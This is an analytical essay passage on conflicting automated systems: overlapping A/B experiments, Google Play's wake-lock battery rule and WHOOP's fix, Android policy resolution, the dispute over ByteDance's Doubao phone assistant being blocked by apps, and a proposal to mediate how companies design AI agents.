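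*Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer resources. LinkedIn assigns people to each experiment independently, so when two experiments overlap, every combination of their versions occurs by chance. The method groups people by whether they encountered the first experiment, the second or both. It compares the relevant versions within each group, then averages the differences, weighted by group size.

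LinkedIn ran one test of new wording and another of a new layout on a page that sells subscriptions. An ordinary analysis put the effect of the best layout at +26.2 percent, averaged over all the wordings in the other test. With the old wording, the effect of that layout was +48.6 percent. The best wording alone gave +62.3 percent, and the two together gave +96.0 percent, less than the sum of their separate effects. Hosseini says that LinkedIn could not have identified the best combination from separate analyses, but those analyses had already picked the same wording and layout. In this case, they found the best combination even though they got the size of the effect wrong.

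The method works less well when one experiment changes who enters the other. In two notification experiments at LinkedIn, 4 percent of people in the first experiment's control group also entered the second, compared with 21 percent of those who got the new version. A phone maker could face the same problem when testing battery rules and app promotions together, because limits on background activity may change which apps people open and therefore which promotions they see.

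Factorial tests can also miss a conflict. Feng and colleagues' Taobao experiment included all four combinations of hand-set and separately trained engines. The separate gains in total sales were 0.66 and 3.09 percent, which add up to 3.75 percent, close to the 3.72 percent gain from both together. The two changes therefore hardly interacted in their effect on total sales, even though the improved main search took sales from the in-shop search. To detect that kind of harm, a company has to measure how each change affects the other team's results.

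Researchers disagree about how much interactions between experiments matter. Hosseini cites evidence that most are small. *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery* (Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley, 2024) found statistically significant interactions among a large proportion of overlapping experiments at an e-commerce company, and these often made changes look better than they were. Both can be right, because a test with millions of users can detect very small interactions. But some interactions are large. *Parallel Experimentation and Competitive Interference on Online Advertising Platforms* (Waisman, Sahni and colleagues, 2025) studied advertisers on the Chinese shopping site JD.com and found that ignoring competitors' actions could make an advertiser's estimate of an ad's effect wrong by a factor of two or more.

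### What companies choose to publish

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that chose which results to release and in how much detail. LinkedIn rescaled the sales measure in Hosseini's example, so the percentages there are better evidence of which combination won than of how much it gained.

The choice of which experiments to continue and publish can distort the evidence in both directions. Sigerson and colleagues report that published work probably exaggerates how often effects reverse, because reversals make interesting papers. But companies tend to stop clearly harmful tests early and reserve long ones for their most important changes, which leaves less evidence about how harm develops. Published accounts of notification systems at LinkedIn and Instagram all describe improvements. A company that built a central arbiter, saw no benefit and removed it would have little reason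 to write about it.

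## Deployed phones: platform rules and disputes between companies

A platform has to publish the rules it sets for other companies. Since 1 March 2026, Google Play's rules have said that if an app drains batteries by keeping too many phones awake in the background, Google may stop recommending it and may put a warning on its store page.

### Google Play's battery rule

A phone can save power by letting its processor sleep when the screen is off. An app can prevent this with a *partial wake lock*, which keeps the processor running while the screen is off. According to Android Developers, some apps request a wake lock themselves, and others get one automatically when they use certain Android functions. Wake locks are useful for tasks such as finishing a large download, but they waste power if an app holds them longer than necessary.

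Jhavar, Brown and Brenner (2025), in *Raising the bar on battery performance*, describe how Google decides that an app has gone too far:

1. Google adds up the time for which the app holds partial wake locks on a phone in 24 hours. If the total exceeds two hours, the session counts as excessive.
2. Google then works out what share of the app's sessions on all phones were excessive over the last 28 days.
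3. If that share is above 5 percent, the app may lose its place in recommendations.

Wake locks are exempt if they are used to play audio, find the phone's location or transfer data at the owner's request, according to Android Developers. Google developed an early version of the measure with Samsung and released the final one in November 2025, almost four months before the penalties began. Yuan (2026) says in *Battery Technical Quality Enforcement is Here* that the penalties would reach the affected apps gradually over the weeks after 1 March.

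### Who pays, and for what

The rule penalizes developers for a side effect of their apps, keeping phones awake, by making those apps less visible in the store. The store's recommender loses little, because it can recommend another app instead. Penalizing the developer makes sense, since only the developer can fix the app. But the penalty probably falls hardest on new apps that depend on recommendations. A well-known messaging app that people search for by name would lose little, even if it kept far more phones awake.

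The rule also measures time instead of energy, so two hours of a nearly idle processor count as much as two hours of heavy work. It doesn't cover the power an app uses while it is on the screen, or other side effects such as unwanted notifications, so a game could send a user 20 promotional messages a day without breaking the rule.

Because the rule sets a threshold, the penalty doesn't rise steadily with the harm, as a price per hour would. Suppose app A holds wake locks for 1 hour and 59 minutes in each of 100 sessions, about 198 hours in total. App B holds them for 3 hours in 6 sessions and not at all in the other 94, 18 hours in total. App A keeps phones awake eleven times as long but has no excessive sessions, while 6 percent of app B's sessions are excessive, which puts it over the limit. With a price per hour, app A would pay eleven times as much as app B. A threshold also gives a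 developer with 40 percent excessive sessions no reason to get down to 10 percent, or one with 4 percent to get down to 1.

On the other hand, a threshold is easier to set than a price, and it gives developers a definite target. It may also help find bugs, because an app that stays awake for hours on a few phones but behaves normally on the rest often has one.

### The WHOOP app

WHOOP makes a wearable strap that tracks sleep and exercise, and its phone app had a bug of this kind. According to *How WHOOP decreased excessive partial wake lock sessions by over 90%* (Tate, Saini and colleagues, 2026), Google's measure flagged 15 percent of the app's sessions as excessive, three times the limit. When the strap wasn't connected, a background task kept waiting for it and held a wake lock until Android's scheduler stopped the task. WHOOP's engineers changed the task to quit at once if the strap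 isn't connected. Within 30 days, the share of excessive sessions fell below 1 percent.

Google published this account three days after the penalties began, so WHOOP must have fixed the bug before it could lose any recommendations. The case suggests that a warning can be enough to get a bug fixed, at least by a company that works closely with Google.

WHOOP engineers Saini, Jagetia and Tuteja describe two faulty tasks in *WHOOP vs. Android Wake Locks*, one responsible for about 4 percentage points of the excess and the other for about 11. They had seen no sign of the problem in app reviews or support requests. They estimate that it added only 0.3 to 1.3 percent of battery drain per affected session, or at most 0.2 percent averaged over all the app's sessions.

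No owner would notice an app that used an extra 0.3 to 1.3 percent of the battery. But if 20 apps on one phone did so on the same day, together they would use 6 to 26 percent, and the owner would have no single app to blame. A store with data from millions of phones can detect such small drains when neither the owner nor the developer can.

Google's announcements describe results for only one app, WHOOP, and don't give the number of apps that have lost recommendations. WHOOP was also an easy case, because the waiting task did nothing useful for anyone.

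### Background work that owners want

Other apps have better reasons to keep a phone awake. Yuan's list of common causes includes detecting falls or car crashes, counting steps, talking to Bluetooth devices, and watching for events from a camera or sound monitor at home. None of these uses has a general exemption.

Yuan suggests ways for developers to use less power, some of which have no downside for the owner. A step counter, for instance, can read totals that the phone has already recorded. For apps that read motion sensors directly, Yuan recommends checking only at intervals and letting the sensor store its readings for 30 seconds or more before waking the processor. A fall takes about a second, so a fall-detection app that checks only at intervals could miss it. Stored readings would capture the fall, but the app might respond half a minute late. For messages, Yuan recommends using Google's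 delivery service where possible, but this makes apps more dependent on the company that wrote the rule.

So the rule makes some useful functions harder to provide, but this isn't evidence that anyone has missed a message or gone without help after a fall. Android's standby buckets are a more direct risk, because they could delay a reminder or message from an app the owner rarely opens.

The buckets mainly restrain apps that the owner ignores, while the store's two-hour limit matters more for apps in regular use, whose background work the owner is most likely to want. The limits for the "working set" bucket add up to about one hour of ordinary background jobs a day, so such jobs can't reach the store's limit by themselves unless the phone is charging. In the "active" bucket, they can run for up to eight hours a day. The division isn't exact, because an app can also hold wake locks outside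 these jobs.

### When the strictest setting wins

Android has rules for conflicts between management programs, such as the software an employer uses to control its staff's phones. Since Android 14, more than one of these programs can set policies on the same phone. The Android Open Source Project's *Device policy resolution framework* explains that, for most policies, Android applies the strictest setting. If one program forbids the camera and another allows it, Android forbids it. For some policies, Android instead uses the most recent setting, combines the programs' lists, or follows a priority order that puts a program that can lock the device ahead of the employer's program.

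Under the strictest-wins rule, the result doesn't depend on which program acted last, so two programs can't keep overwriting each other as the radio apps did in Sultana and colleagues' experiment. Android also notifies each program whether its policy is in force, and again if that changes. The store's recommender gets no such notification when Adaptive Battery cuts off a recommended app.

The rule suits security, where one wrong permission can do more damage than several unnecessary restrictions. It would suit notifications less well. If five agents could each block messages, and each independently blocked 2 percent of the wanted ones, the owner would lose almost 10 percent of them (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096), and adding another agent could only increase the losses.

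### The Doubao phone

Management programs have to accept Android's decisions, but no one had that kind of authority over the companies in China's dispute about AI assistants. On 1 December 2025, TikTok's owner ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with ByteDance's assistant Doubao built into the operating system. An owner could ask Doubao to compare prices in several shopping apps, order food or answer a message. Doubao did this by reading the screen and simulating taps. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) report in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* that Doubao relied on a permission that phone makers typically reserve for their own system software.

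Within days, WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, logged some users out when Doubao tried to operate it. The apps of two large banks told users to turn the assistant off. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, its payment partner Alipay and Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* also restricted users of the phone, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). ByteDance stopped Doubao from operating WeChat. It then limited the assistant in financial apps, some competitive games and apps that reward people for activity, as China Daily (2025) reports.

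In its defence, ByteDance said that Doubao used its special permission only with the owner's consent and would not make payments or confirm anyone's identity. It also objected to blanket restrictions that deny people the right to use AI. The legal scholar Liu Xiaochun similarly told China Daily that an assistant with explicit authorisation lawfully expresses the user's intent, provided it also follows the rules on personal data.

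The app companies had security reasons to object. Sacks (2026) explains in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that banks could not distinguish the assistant's actions from the owner's, which made fraud harder to detect. One widely shared video showed a user's bank balance appearing on other devices where the user had logged in to Doubao. The owner's consent also doesn't cover the other people whose messages appear in chats on the screen.

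They also had commercial reasons. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, warns that agents threaten advertising revenue by reducing the time people spend in apps. If Doubao picks a product for the phone's owner, Taobao may still make the sale, but it has less chance to show the owner advertisements. Lost revenue and the risk of fraud are both side effects of the assistant, but fraud harms the owner, who may be glad to see fewer advertisements.

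WeChat denied acting deliberately and said its existing security controls might have reacted to the assistant. If so, the conflict was implicit, because software built to stop fraud blocked an assistant its designers hadn't considered. If Tencent instead blocked a competitor on purpose, the conflict came from a business decision. Users would have seen the same error message either way, and the published reports don't show which explanation is correct.

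### A protocol for refusing

In September 2026, ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant on a new phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) reports that this time ByteDance published a protocol that lets developers reject the assistant completely or only for certain pages and actions.

According to 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), Doubao could at first operate only apps whose developers had agreed. After 30 days, ByteDance began to treat silence as permission and to open the remaining apps in stages, based on risk. Developers who didn't want the assistant in their apps then had to opt out.

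Many developers refused. Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* counts 65 apps linked to Tencent, 23 to Alibaba, 14 to the video company Kuaishou and 11 to the delivery company Meituan. Together these make up three quarters of the list. A week later the list had 166 apps, according to 凤凰网's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026). Owners can still use all these apps by hand.

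The list gives no reasons. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026) suggests privacy for messaging apps, disputed payments for shops, fairness for games and competition for AI apps. Rivalry is a more likely explanation for the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi, since neither is a bank or a shop. The security argument seems stronger for banks, because ByteDance itself now keeps Doubao out of financial apps without waiting for their developers to refuse, though 凤凰网 notes that regulation may also have played a part.

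These reports establish that an app's maker can block an assistant that the phone's owner has approved, but not how much owners lost as a result. A count of refusals gives a rarely used app the same weight as WeChat, which many people in China use all day. *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名* (罗, 2026) mentions buyers who complained that many common apps didn't work on the phone, but nobody has published a survey of owners or a count of the frauds that the restrictions prevented.

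Even a visible failure can be hard to explain from outside. On 24 September, *Honor of Kings* forced some NaviX Ultra users to log out. ByteDance said its assistant had not touched the game, and three weeks later Yicai still described the cause as unconfirmed. Press reports also favour open disputes, because a quiet agreement between two companies on how an assistant may use an app would attract much less attention.

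### Several assistants on one phone

Doubao is one of many assistants competing for the same phone owners. According to figures from the research company QuestMobile, reported by Caixin (2025), 535 million people used assistants from the six largest phone makers in September 2025, 287 million used separate AI apps, and 706 million used AI features inside other apps. These add up to about 1.5 billion, more than China's population, so many people must use at least two kinds. Phone makers can influence which assistant an owner reaches first. Samsung, for example, lets owners of its Galaxy A phones open Google's Gemini with the side button.

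An assistant can also favour its maker's services without being programmed to. In its first month on the new phone, Doubao could operate only system apps, ZTE's and ByteDance's own apps, and a few others whose developers had agreed, according to 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*. Kuaishou has since refused permission, so Doubao can't operate Kuaishou's video app, which competes with ByteDance's Douyin. Competitors' refusals therefore make ByteDance's services more convenient on this phone.

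Tencent is instead developing ways for assistants to use apps with permission. *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* (符, 2026) reports that developers of the small programs inside WeChat can now authorise AI to use their services. Tencent is also working with phone makers such as Honor so that their assistants can use some WeChat functions. An assistant that calls an approved function is less likely to press the wrong button than one that reads the screen. But the app's maker decides which functions to offer, and a shop has little reason to include one that compares its prices with a competitor's.

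Most phone makers that ByteDance approached declined to give Doubao deep access to their systems, according to Caixin. Many preferred to build their own AI features. Varakantham suggests that apps could charge assistants for access or share revenue with them. This might persuade more apps to cooperate, but an assistant that earned a share of sales would have a reason to recommend the shop that paid most.

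### Mediating between the companies that design agents

Companies choose how to build their agents before those agents interact on a phone. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that a mediator should influence these design choices. They treat design as a game in which each company i picks an agent aᵢ from those available to it. The company's payoff uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) is its expected benefit from the interaction of all the chosen agents, minus its costs. Welfare is the sum of the companies' payoffs.

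In their example, two companies use AI agents to negotiate a contract. Each chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and company 2 can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes negotiation more efficient, but it also helps company 2 to get a larger share. Each cell gives company 1's payoff, then company 2's:

| Company 2's choice | Company 1: expensive | Company 1: cheap |
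|---|---|---|
| **Expensive, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Cheap, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Expensive, tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Cheap, tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Company 1 always does better with a cheap model, and company 2 always does better with a cheap model and the tool. Each therefore ends up with 3.90, although both would do better if both used expensive models and no tool.

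If a mediator bans the tool, both companies still choose cheap models, but their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises to 8.47, the highest in the table. Company 2 loses 0.05, so it would oppose the ban. But company 1 gains 0.72 and could pay company 2 compensation of 0.10, leaving both better off than without the ban.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also tried their idea on data from negotiations between 13 older language models. Allowing only models from Google's Gemini family raised equilibrium welfare by about 11 percent. Recommending pairs of models, and rewarding companies when both followed the recommendation, raised it by about 30 percent. The rewards equaled about 10 percent of the original welfare. These figures were calculated from average payoffs, and no real companies changed their agents.

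Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss the objection that markets may correct themselves and that a badly designed intervention can make things worse. In their own test, the restriction to Gemini models worked only because they also excluded one older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model available, the companies could have settled on a worse outcome than the one without mediation. A mediator therefore needs accurate estimates of the payoffs, and ByteDance and Tencent have little reason to reveal theirs.

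A bigger problem for phones is that welfare in these examples includes only the companies that design the agents. ByteDance and Tencent could both gain from an agreement to fill the assistant's answers with advertisements, and welfare by this measure would rise even though the phone's owner was worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest adding affected outsiders to the game as players, but someone would then have to estimate the owner's payoff.

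It is also unclear who could mediate. ByteDance wrote the protocol for refusals but is a party to the dispute. Google sets many of the rules on Android phones outside China, but it also makes an assistant. A government could be more independent. People in China's technology industry told Sacks that regulators were watching how the first Doubao phone worked in practice before deciding whether to intervene.
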